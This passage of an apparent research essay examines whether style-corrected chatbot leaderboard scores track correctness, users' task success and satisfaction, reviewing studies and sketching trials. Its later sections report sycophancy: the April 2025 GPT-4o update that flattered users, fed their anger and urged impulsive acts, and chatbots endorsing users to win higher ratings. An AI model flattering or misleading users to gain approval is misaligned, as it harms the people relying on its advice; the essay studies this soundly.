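A model that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three columns. The Skywork model had the highest average in the study, but it did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Its accuracies convert to log-odds of 2.09, 1.08 and −0.14, so an elaborate style and correctness each added about 1.1 to the log-odds that it preferred an answer. SOLAR showed the opposite bias and did better when the right answer was plainer.

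SOLAR's results show how to detect overcorrection. Overcorrection can raise accuracy on the hard pairs, so a team testing a correction should report accuracy on all three groups. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, uses the benchmark's three groups to check whether a model relies on length and markdown.

RM-Bench doesn't control perfectly for length. In the detailed style, the wrong chat answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so even the normal pairs give a small advantage to any model that favors longer answers.

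In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether judge models can recognize a correct answer. They asked GPT-4o difficult questions several times and kept 350 pairs in which one of its answers was right and another was wrong. Because the same model wrote both, the answers usually had a similar style. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, did only slightly better than guessing. It is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current judges, but it shows that removing style differences doesn't guarantee that a judge will assess substance. Correcting verdicts for length won't help if the judge can't find the error.

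### Do voters choose the correct answer?

A paired-answer test of Arena's voters would be very informative, but no one appears to have published one. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdsourced voters make mistakes on hard problems and may favor answers that are longer or merely sound plausible, but they tested judge models, not voters. *BigCodeArena* (2025) makes a similar argument about programming. Two programs for a photo gallery can look equally reasonable as text, so a voter has to run them to find out which one works.

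The best available evidence comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They collected 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons with the users' votes. They also had four models answer questions from five benchmarks 32 times each, checked the answers, and formed pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. One of the scoring rules they tried on both sets simply chose the longer answer:

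| Type of task | Longer answer won the vote | Longer answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.5% | 50% |
| Programming | 61.4% | 31% |
| Instruction following | 57.1% | 52% |
| All tasks in each set | 59.8% | 46% |

The left column uses questions from Arena's users and the right column uses benchmark questions, so the questions in each row match only by type. For example, Arena's users may ask for an explanation of their code, which would make a longer answer better, while the programming benchmark only runs the code.

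Even so, the right column matters for the omitted-correctness problem. Arena's length coefficient comes largely from differences among answers by the same model, and it penalizes correctness if a model's longer answers are more often right. In these pairs, the longer answers weren't more often right, and in programming they were usually wrong. On tasks like these, correctness probably doesn't explain why longer answers win votes, and a correction is more likely to remove too little than too much. The evidence covers only four models from 2024. A bare final answer and a full worked solution also count as equally correct, so the evidence doesn't measure completeness.

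The same paper contains a second hint in favor of correction. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of one chatbot, then collected 12,190 Arena votes on the results to see which tests of a reward model predicted its chatbot's success with voters. Accuracy at predicting human preferences was the best predictor. When they replaced the raw Arena scores with style-corrected ones, tests based on preferences predicted the scores slightly less well, while tests based on correctness did as well as before. The correction seems to have removed something voters reward that has little to do with being right. This could easily be chance, though, because the change was slight and there were only nine chatbots.

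An arena could test its voters by adding questions with known answers to those it suggests to visitors, as RSI Arena already let visitors draw a question from a bank. The arena would keep the battles in which exactly one answer was correct and record whether that answer was the longer one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used a similar setup to find which language models judged most like people. In that study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 mathematics problems with known solutions.

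In a hypothetical example, voters choose the correct answer 70% of the time when it is longer and 54% of the time when it is shorter. The corresponding log-odds are 0.85 and 0.16. Their average, 0.50, is the effect of being correct, and half their difference, 0.34, is the effect of being longer. About 290 votes, split equally between the two cases, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 54%.

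These numbers also show what a correctness-adjusted regression would find. Its length coefficient would be 0.34. The coefficient without correctness depends on how often the correct answer is the longer one:

| How often the correct answer is longer | Longer answer's share of votes | Length coefficient without correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.8% | 0.52 |
| 46% | 57.0% | 0.28 |

Voters behave identically in both rows. In the first, a third of the ordinary coefficient comes from voters rewarding correct answers, so the correction subtracts too much. In the second, which uses the overall rate from Frick and colleagues' pairs, the ordinary coefficient is too small, so the correction leaves some length bias.

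No published study of arena votes appears to have added correctness to the style regression in this way. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zilinskas and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct. Most arena prompts have no answer key, so researchers would have to solve them first or restrict the analysis to questions with checkable answers. Adding correctness would also lower the coefficient only to the extent that voters recognize correct answers, since they can't reward correctness they don't recognize.

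### How much benchmarks can settle

Checkable tasks make up a limited share of what people ask chatbots. In RSI Arena, 12% of the questions that a language model could classify were mathematics, 8% were reasoning puzzles and 8% were coding. In the French data, a rough keyword sort put about 1% of battles under mathematics and 7% under code. An anchor can't support claims about the advice, emails and explanations that make up much of the rest. It can still reveal a fault in the style correction, because Arena applies the same style coefficients to checkable and uncheckable prompts. If a correction penalized correct answers in mathematics, users with mathematics questions would get a worse ranking, even if the correction worked well for emails.

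*Contamination*, where test questions end up in a model's training data, can also inflate benchmark scores. This can easily happen by accident. In RSI Arena, the agent MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed more than 200,000 rows from its public training data after checking them for benchmark questions. Newly written questions reduce the risk. A paired-answer test is also less vulnerable than a ranking comparison, because voters should still prefer a memorized correct answer to a wrong one.

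A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so their order depends on luck. Saturation matters for style correction because leaderboard positions are most contested at the top. Test designers can keep only the questions that separate good answers from bad ones. Frick and colleagues generally discarded any question that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

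The number of models is harder to increase. Versions of one chatbot share training data, strengths and habits of style, so 38 models provide less evidence than 38 unrelated ones would. The intervals in the French comparison are therefore probably too narrow. Zilinskas and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out one developer at a time, and their interpretation stayed the same. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a single company, but it doesn't add independent models. Paired-answer tests can use thousands of prompts instead of a few dozen models, which makes small effects much easier to detect.

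The most serious objection is that a good measure of preference doesn't have to track capability. If a corrected score means preference at equal style, a model could deserve first place for explaining things patiently and understanding vague requests, even if other models solve harder math problems. A low correlation with FrontierMath then wouldn't be a flaw in the score. But this objection isn't available to anyone who claims the corrected score measures substance or intrinsic ability, because both include correctness.

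It is also weaker for individual prompts with a right answer. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. Few people who ask for the dose of a medicine would knowingly choose a well-formatted wrong number. If both numbers are right, the anchor records a tie, even if only one answer explains how to measure the dose.

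## Whether users complete their tasks

*Task success* is an outcome measured on the user's own work after they get help from a chatbot, such as a program that passes its tests, a correct decision about medical care, or the time taken to reach either. It differs from correctness, which describes the chatbot's answer. *Understanding the Human-LLM Dynamic*, a 2024 survey of research on programming with language models, makes the same separation between measures of the user, such as time taken, and measures of the code a model writes. Task success also differs from the user's opinion of the help, because people can like an answer that misled them.

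Suppose a parent asks how much of a liquid medicine to give a child. One chatbot gives the right dose in two sentences. Another gives a correct 700-word answer that covers three age groups, two strengths of the medicine and the signs of an overdose. The parent reads the wrong figure from the long answer and measures out twice the right dose. An expert would grade both answers as correct and might call the long one more complete. The parent might also have voted for it because it looked thorough. Evaluators could learn that the short answer was better for this parent only by checking how much medicine the parent measured out.

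This makes task success a good criterion for a corrected score meant to measure what users would prefer on reflection. It is less suitable for a score meant only to predict votes between answers of equal style, because voters may not notice which answer would have helped them more.

### A trial with discordant pairs

To validate a correction, researchers could choose several pairs of models that the raw and corrected rankings put in opposite orders. They would write tasks with a fixed test of success, randomly assign each participant to one model, and hide its name. Participants would then ask the model whatever they liked until they finished or ran out of time. Without random assignment, skilled people may choose different chatbots from beginners, which would make the chatbots that skilled people chose look more helpful than they are.

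For each pair, the researchers would calculate

advantage of the correction = P(success | model favored by the corrected ranking) − P(success | model favored by the raw ranking)

A positive average supports the corrected ranking, and a negative one supports the raw ranking. Distinguishing success rates of 50% and 55% takes about 3,100 people, as in the proposed arena trial of formatting. The expert-grading test needed only 780 decisive pairs because each grader saw both answers, whereas each person here works with only one of the two models.

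If the six discordant pairs in a trial contained twelve different models, and the corrected ranking were right about all six, chance would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. With only five pairs, the result would miss the usual 5% cutoff even if the ranking were right about all five. Testing each of six pairs separately would take about 18,600 people. A single average over all six could take as few as 3,100, but it would apply only to those twelve models and might hide pairs where the corrected ranking was wrong.

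### Style that helps the reader

An expert grading for correctness gives the same mark to two answers that state the same facts. But the research on teaching materials that Zilinskas and colleagues cite suggests that headings and bold text may help people use what they read, and the table of rents would probably save its reader some mistakes. If so, style is part of what makes an answer useful, and measuring task success can capture that benefit.

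The trial therefore needs a second arm that varies style within one model. Everyone in this arm would use the same chatbot, and the site would randomly show formatted or plain versions of its answers, as in the proposed arena trial. It could vary length in the same way, by adding repetition but no information. Combined with the arena trial's findings on votes, the results would have different implications for the correction:

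| Effect of formatting on votes | Effect on task success | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Raises them | Raises it | The correction removes credit for something useful |
| Raises them | None | The correction removes an appeal that doesn't help people finish |
| Raises them | Lowers it | The correction is too weak, because it removes the advantage but adds no penalty |
| None | Raises it | Neither the raw nor the corrected score credits a real benefit |

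The second arm should include wrong answers, because formatting can make those easier to follow too. Suppose formatting raises the share of people who act on an answer from 70% to 80%. If the model is right 90% of the time, nine more people in every hundred act correctly and one more acts on an error. If it is right half the time, five more act correctly and five more act on an error.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 15 reasoning problems with explanations by GPT-5. Seven of the explanations ended in a wrong conclusion that the researchers had planted. People rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong explanations of medium length, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. They accepted 71% to 81% of the correct explanations, with little difference between lengths.

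These results are weak evidence that a long answer can make an error harder to spot. The seven wrong explanations were split among three lengths, leaving only two or three at each, so the medium ones may have contained more obvious errors. In a better test, researchers would prepare each explanation at all three lengths and randomly choose which version each participant saw. Friedman and colleagues also note that little research exists on the effects of bullet points and paragraphs.

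### Do programmers prefer the models that make them faster?

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared preferences with productivity. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI. The others used one of seven language models, either in a chat window or as an autocomplete tool that suggests code as the programmer types. The team assigned people at random, except for a GPT-4o group that it added later. The control group averaged 400 seconds per task. Results for the three families of models with both kinds of tool were:

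| Models | Seconds per task, compared with control | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers saved time with the larger CodeLlama but not with the smaller one, yet programmers accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it less helpful. In the chat groups, people with the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster than people with the smaller one (95% interval, 2.8% to 38.7%).

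Mozannar and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that preferences don't correlate with performance. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, so the measures disagree only about the two CodeLlama models. Those two didn't differ significantly in accepted suggestions (p = 0.19) or in copying. No model significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

Style was probably not the main reason programmers disliked the larger CodeLlama. In the follow-up survey, its chat users complained about speed more often than other groups, and it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. Autocomplete users often said its suggestions didn't fit their existing code. Correcting for length and formatting would fix neither problem. Adjusting for loading time might help. However, slower answers won more votes in Scale AI's data, so the same correction could push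 scores in opposite directions on the two sites.

Some chat users complained about the time it took to read long explanations, and one wanted only code unless they had asked for more. A programmer voting on two answers in an arena doesn't have to finish the program, so they may be more patient with a long explanation.

How often programmers kept the suggestions they had accepted, another sign of preference, did match the time savings. The team checked accepted suggestions after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and programmers were more likely to have kept those from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama. Accepting a suggestion shows only that it looked promising, so keeping it is better evidence that it was useful.

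In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that how much users liked a model did not always match how well they did with it. They used their framework, HALIE, which compares users' own experience with outside measures, to study 1,015 interactions with four early language models. In one of the five tasks, 350 people spent half an hour on a crossword and could ask a model for help.

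Users rated text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, clearly the most helpful, at 3.1 out of 5. They also filled in the most correct letters with it, 63% on average. But it led to significantly higher accuracy on only one of the five puzzles, and on another its users did worse. The much smaller text-babbage-001 came second for helpfulness but last for accuracy, at 47%, though its gap from the two middle models (55% and 56%) may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still worth measuring how well users complete the task as well as how helpful they find the model.

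### Correct models and unsuccessful users

A model that answers correctly by itself may do much worse when a person asks the questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured the difference on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They gave each question directly to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then asked people to answer it after chatting with one of the models. The main study had 650 participants, and the full dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

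When the models worked alone and could answer in their own words, GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points when people could consult the chatbot immediately, and to 5 when they had to try the question themselves first. Across individual questions, the accuracy of the models working alone had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using them. Sampling error alone doesn't explain such a low correlation, which would have been at least 0.88 if both accuracies had followed the same pattern.

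This is partly because people rarely copied the question word for word. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the question wrong even though GPT-4o always answered it correctly on its own. The chatbot had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In the rest, it gave no clear answer or a wrong one, often because the user had left out something important. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they can reward a model for handling vague requests well, an ability that a benchmark would not measure.

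The 36% are closer to the misread dose, because the correct answer was on the screen and the user still chose another. The same thing happened more often in a study of medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally would, such as a search engine.

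Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were about as good as the control group at choosing the level of care, but significantly worse at naming conditions.

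The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, which means many users saw a relevant condition but left it out of their answers. Command R+ mentioned one most often, in 73% of conversations, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance, but the example shows why researchers can't infer users' success from what appears in the chat.

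There isn't enough evidence to attribute much of this to length. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and users were barely better than the models at picking the correct ones. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message also left out information the model needed. A trial that showed users the same advice at different lengths could separate the effect of length from these other causes.

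Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well people would do with a model. A correction could therefore make a preference score agree more closely with such benchmarks without making the score better at identifying the chatbot that helps patients most.

### Felt and measured help

People can also misjudge how much AI has helped them with their own work. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach,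 2026, blog post).

A gap that large is a reason not to treat a user's impression as a measure of success. METR didn't compare chatbots, though, so its result doesn't show that preference rankings are wrong. The order would change only if people overestimate some chatbots' help more than others', as they might when answers are long and polished.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. AI probably helps most with those people and tasks.

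A trial of discordant pairs would partly avoid this problem, since everyone would have a chatbot. But people assigned to a worse chatbot than their usual one might still give up or save their hardest tasks for later. Fixed tasks, one of METR's proposed alternatives, would prevent them from choosing which tasks to include. Researchers would also need to compare dropout rates between models. Bean and colleagues did this and found no evidence of a difference among the 101 people who left partway through the main task.

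### What the existing trials imply for a correction

None of these studies compares a raw ranking with a corrected one. In the study closest to the proposed trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Each additional year of model progress reduced task time by about 8%. Expert graders didn't give higher marks to work people did with newer models, although the models' unaided work did improve with more training computation. The result may depend on the job. In an earlier paper with the same title, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in training computation improved both speed and grades among 300 translators.

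If Arena has rated those 13 models, a researcher could check whether the models' raw or corrected Arena scores better predict how the professionals did. This would take little work because the data already exist. However, each model had only about 36 users, and the raw and corrected scores would probably rank most of the models in the same order, so a clear result is unlikely.

The other trials give a reason to test corrections against task success, but they don't show that a correction would pass. Preferences and productivity may have diverged for the two CodeLlama models because of slow replies and poorly matched suggestions, which a style correction doesn't adjust for. To show that a correction works, researchers would need cases where the model that lost votes because its answers were plain or brief also helped people more.

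The shrinking gap in *ChatBench* also suggests that many changes in rank make little practical difference. Discordant pairs usually consist of models with similar scores. If a 5-point gap shrank in the same proportion as the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, it would be only 1 or 2 points among users. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 20,000 people. If a trial found no difference between two models, someone choosing a chatbot could pick the cheaper one, but the trial wouldn't show which ranking was right.

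### What it costs

Paying participants is surprisingly cheap when the tasks are short:

| Study | Models | People per model | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 7 | 25–35 | $15 gift card |
| Chang and colleagues (main study) | 2 | about 325 | $5, plus 10 cents per correct answer |
| Bean and colleagues | 3 | about 325 | £2.25 |
| Merali's professionals | 13 | about 36 | $15 per task, doubled for good work |

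Testing six pairs separately would take 18,600 people, which would cost about £42,000 at £2.25 each or about $280,000 at $15 each. Recruitment and preparation add to this. Merali turned away about 90% of applicants at screening. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to write the medical scenarios and set the correct answers, and had to replace 98 participants because the models failed to reply.

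Differences between people are a bigger obstacle than pay. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, the average task took 358 seconds, with a standard deviation of 153. If that spread describes the differences between participants, a trial with 30 people per model would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 110 seconds. Detecting an 8% difference, the size of a year's progress in Merali's experiment, would take around 450 people per model.

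Researchers could reduce this noise by having each person use both models in a pair on different tasks, in random order, so that a fast programmer contributes to both averages. But people learn as they go and may carry habits from one chatbot to the next. Mozannar and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition because the sessions were too short for switching.

Simulated users are even cheaper, but they need testing against real ones. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, which raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to 0.64. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients, which had no such training, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. A simulator that reads every word of a long answer would not make a reader's mistakes, such as taking the dose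 from the wrong row, so it could miss the effect that a length trial is meant to measure.

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, but by the time their paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released several newer generations of models. This delay is a serious problem for choosing a chatbot today. It matters less for validating a correction, because an old discordant pair can still show whether the raw or the corrected ranking was right about those two models. Researchers have to run the trial before companies withdraw the models, or choose models with public weights and save the rankings from the same date.

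## Whether users are satisfied

*Satisfaction* is a user's own judgment of whether a chatbot's help was good enough. It differs from task success because someone can finish a task and still resent how long it took. It also covers requests that the other criteria mostly leave out, such as help with a letter of condolence, where the user can say whether they were glad they sent it.

### Five measures

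Researchers and companies measure satisfaction in at least five ways, and these differ in how much the user knows at the time:

| Measure | When the user gives it | What the user knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after a session | At the end of the conversation, or later if a survey follows up | How the conversation went and, in a later survey, perhaps the outcome |
| Feedback button (thumbs up or down) | Usually just after an answer | What the answer says and how it looks |
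| Satisfaction inferred from the conversation | While typing the next messages | Anything they tried between messages |
| Return visits | Days or weeks later | Perhaps the outcome |
| Choice in a live A/B test | When two answers appear side by side | What the two answers say and how they look |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their behavior with everyone else's. If the company asks users to choose between two answers, they know no more than Arena voters do, so their choices probably have much the same style bias. Only a follow-up survey or a return visit is likely to come after the user has acted on the answer.

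### Judgment before and after the outcome

The argument for using satisfaction to validate a correction has three steps:

1. People judge an answer better after acting on it than at first sight.
2. Later satisfaction therefore depends less on style than an immediate vote does.
3. Later satisfaction can therefore show whether the corrected score is better than the raw one.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the first step with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. One chatbot was trained on simulated ratings made before the outcome, and the other on simulated ratings made after it.

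| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots got about the same immediate ratings, although one of them often led people to buy the wrong product. Their later ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence for the first step when the outcome is clear. But the experimenters told buyers directly whether they had made a mistake, and people rarely get such clear feedback outside an experiment. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on back pain and recovers in two weeks can't tell whether the advice helped.

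*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, suggests that users can be satisfied with a conversation when they don't discover a mistake in it. The study used a language model to sort more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. It flagged those with signs that Claude might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion about being watched. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief.

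Conversations in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice had a much lower share of positive ratings. The method partly explains this, because the model identified many of these cases by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The lower share is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that acting on an answer improves users' judgment of it.

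### Liking the same formatting twice

Asking users to rate an answer again later may not remove their bias toward its formatting. A buyer who learns that a television lacks the 8K resolution a chatbot claimed it had has reason to doubt the chatbot's honesty, but no reason to like its formatting less. They may also remember their first opinion and stick to it. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model of satisfaction in which each judgment depends partly on the judgments before it.

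Liang and colleagues' experiment can't resolve this question because they didn't vary length or formatting independently of honesty. A direct test would randomize formatting, as in the proposed arena trial, and ask half of each group for a rating immediately and the other half a week later. If formatting raised the immediate ratings by 0.3 points and the later ones by 0.1, two-thirds of its effect would have disappeared after a week.

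Detecting this change would take about 950 people in each of the four groups, assuming a standard deviation of 1.1 points, like that of the later ratings for the more honest chatbot. Paying all 3,800 people £2.25 each, the rate in the medical trial, would cost about £8,500. The researchers would have to recruit more people if many didn't answer the later survey.

Even a real reduction in style bias might not be enough for the third step. In the earlier example, a full correction improved the score's match with a criterion only if the criterion's style bias was below about 0.41. If the bias fell from 0.5 in immediate votes to 0.3 in later ratings, the later ratings would correctly favor the corrected score, but if it fell from 0.9 to 0.6, they would still favor the raw one.

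### PARADISE

Evaluators of telephone systems faced a related question in the 1990s: how much does satisfaction depend on success, and how much on the effort of getting there? Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed a regression to answer it. The performance of a dialogue is

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N converts each quantity into standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and utterances are comparable. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression of users' satisfaction ratings on success and costs.

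The measure of success is the share of details, such as the departure city, that the system and caller got right, adjusted for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details callers actually get right, and P(E) is the share expected by chance. If P(A) is 79.5% and P(E) is 7.9%, κ is 0.777.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data from 16 callers to two train timetable systems. System A confirmed each detail explicitly, while System B usually assumed it had heard correctly and moved on. The regression gave

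performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

Two callers both found the right train, so each has a κ of 1, which is 0.73 standard deviations above average. The first spent 10 utterances on repairs and the second spent half an utterance (an utterance that serves two purposes counts half toward each). The average was 18.5 and the standard deviation 12.3, so their repair counts were 0.69 and 1.47 standard deviations below average. Their performance scores are 0.83 and 1.43, and the second caller was also more satisfied, with a rating of 6 against 4.

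System A got more details right on average, but System B had the higher performance score because its callers had fewer misunderstandings to repair. If real users' satisfaction followed the same pattern, validating against satisfaction could favor a chatbot that completes fewer tasks.

To find out whether style affects satisfaction apart from success, researchers could add style features to the regression:

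satisfaction = α · N(success) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ) + Σ δⱼ · N(styleⱼ)

If δ for bold text is close to zero, bold text has little association with satisfaction among people who were equally successful and spent the same time and effort. If δ is positive, people were happier with answers that had more bold text even though they did no better. They may have liked the look, or the answers may have been easier to read in a way that the measures of time and effort missed. Longer answers take more time to read, so a regression that holds time fixed leaves out one of the main reasons to dislike them. Researchers should fit the regression both with and without time.

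Measuring success poorly can also create a false style effect. Suppose satisfaction depends only on success, with a weight of 0.5, and success and formatting have a correlation of 0.3. If 40% of the variation in measured success is random error, a regression of satisfaction on measured success and formatting gives formatting a coefficient of about 0.06, compared with 0.37 for success. The formatting coefficient is above zero because formatting carries information about success that the measure missed. Randomly assigning the formatting would remove this problem.

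Walker and colleagues warned against applying one system's weights to another without testing them. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* reports that when researchers trained the regression on one telephone system and tested it on another, its accuracy depended heavily on the system tested, and it couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

### Flattering answers

Satisfaction also introduces a bias toward *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with the user or flattery of them and has little to do with length or formatting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or questioned their actions.

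In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether they would still have been as pleased after another argument with the friend or relative they had discussed.

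In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote both kinds of answer in either a warm, human tone or a neutral, mechanical one. Agreement raised ratings of quality and willingness to return, but tone had no significant effect on either. Correcting for emotional tone, as Arena's sentiment control does, would therefore probably leave most of the reward for agreement in place. If a correction did lower a flattering chatbot's rank, the change would look like a mistake when checked against immediate satisfaction ratings.

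### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how satisfaction measures misled OpenAI, even though it had access to far more data than any outside researcher. The company had changed the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in several ways, including rewarding the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs up. Before releasing the update, it ran its usual automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The A/B test tracked thumbs up and down, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

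Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April, it was clear that the model was flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the old version the next day and later called the release "the wrong call".

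Part of this validation was circular, because OpenAI trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings as one measure of whether the training had worked. OpenAI thinks these ratings probably contributed to the model's sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers, but several other changes may have too. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

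The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. The episode is a reason to investigate disagreements between experts and satisfaction measures. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such doubts even if the A/B results look good.

### Whose satisfaction?

An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose formatting raises satisfaction by 0.3 points for 70% of users and lowers it by 0.4 for the other 30%. The average still rises by 0.09 points. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

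*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tried to measure such differences among 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. It ranked up to 20 models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.04 when the rankings were computed with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update a model's score after each battle. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

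The data don't justify such a strong conclusion, because each user cast very few votes. The average user asked 59 questions, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of that user's battles. If all 115 people had identical tastes, and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 points on Arena's scale, six battles would still leave an error of at least 0.82 log-odds in each model's estimated strength. A user's ranking would then correlate with the true one at about 0.57 at best, and the figure of 0.43 isn't far below that. The large gap between 0.04 and 0.43, both calculated from the same votes, is another sign that the individual rankings are unstable.

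A better test would split each user's votes into two random halves and rank the models from each half. If a user's two rankings agree with each other more than with other users' rankings, the differences between users reflect taste. Otherwise, they are mostly noise.

Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence of real differences between users. They trained a neural network to predict a user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of that user's questions. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the network reduced the prediction error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. But they tested it on only 18 users and had chosen its design by its performance on those same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

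Reporting satisfaction separately for people who prefer short answers and people who prefer long ones would help validate a correction. Researchers should determine these preferences from earlier conversations, because grouping people by their ratings of the models in the test would itself make the groups differ.

### What it costs

The feedback button costs a company little, but most users don't press it, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose chatbot A satisfies 800 of its 1,000 users and chatbot B satisfies 750 of its 1,000. For both chatbots, 6% of dissatisfied users leave feedback. Only 2% of A's satisfied users do, compared with 4% of B's, because B flatters people. A gets 16 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down, an approval rate of 57%. B gets 30 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, a rate of 67%, although it satisfied fewer people.

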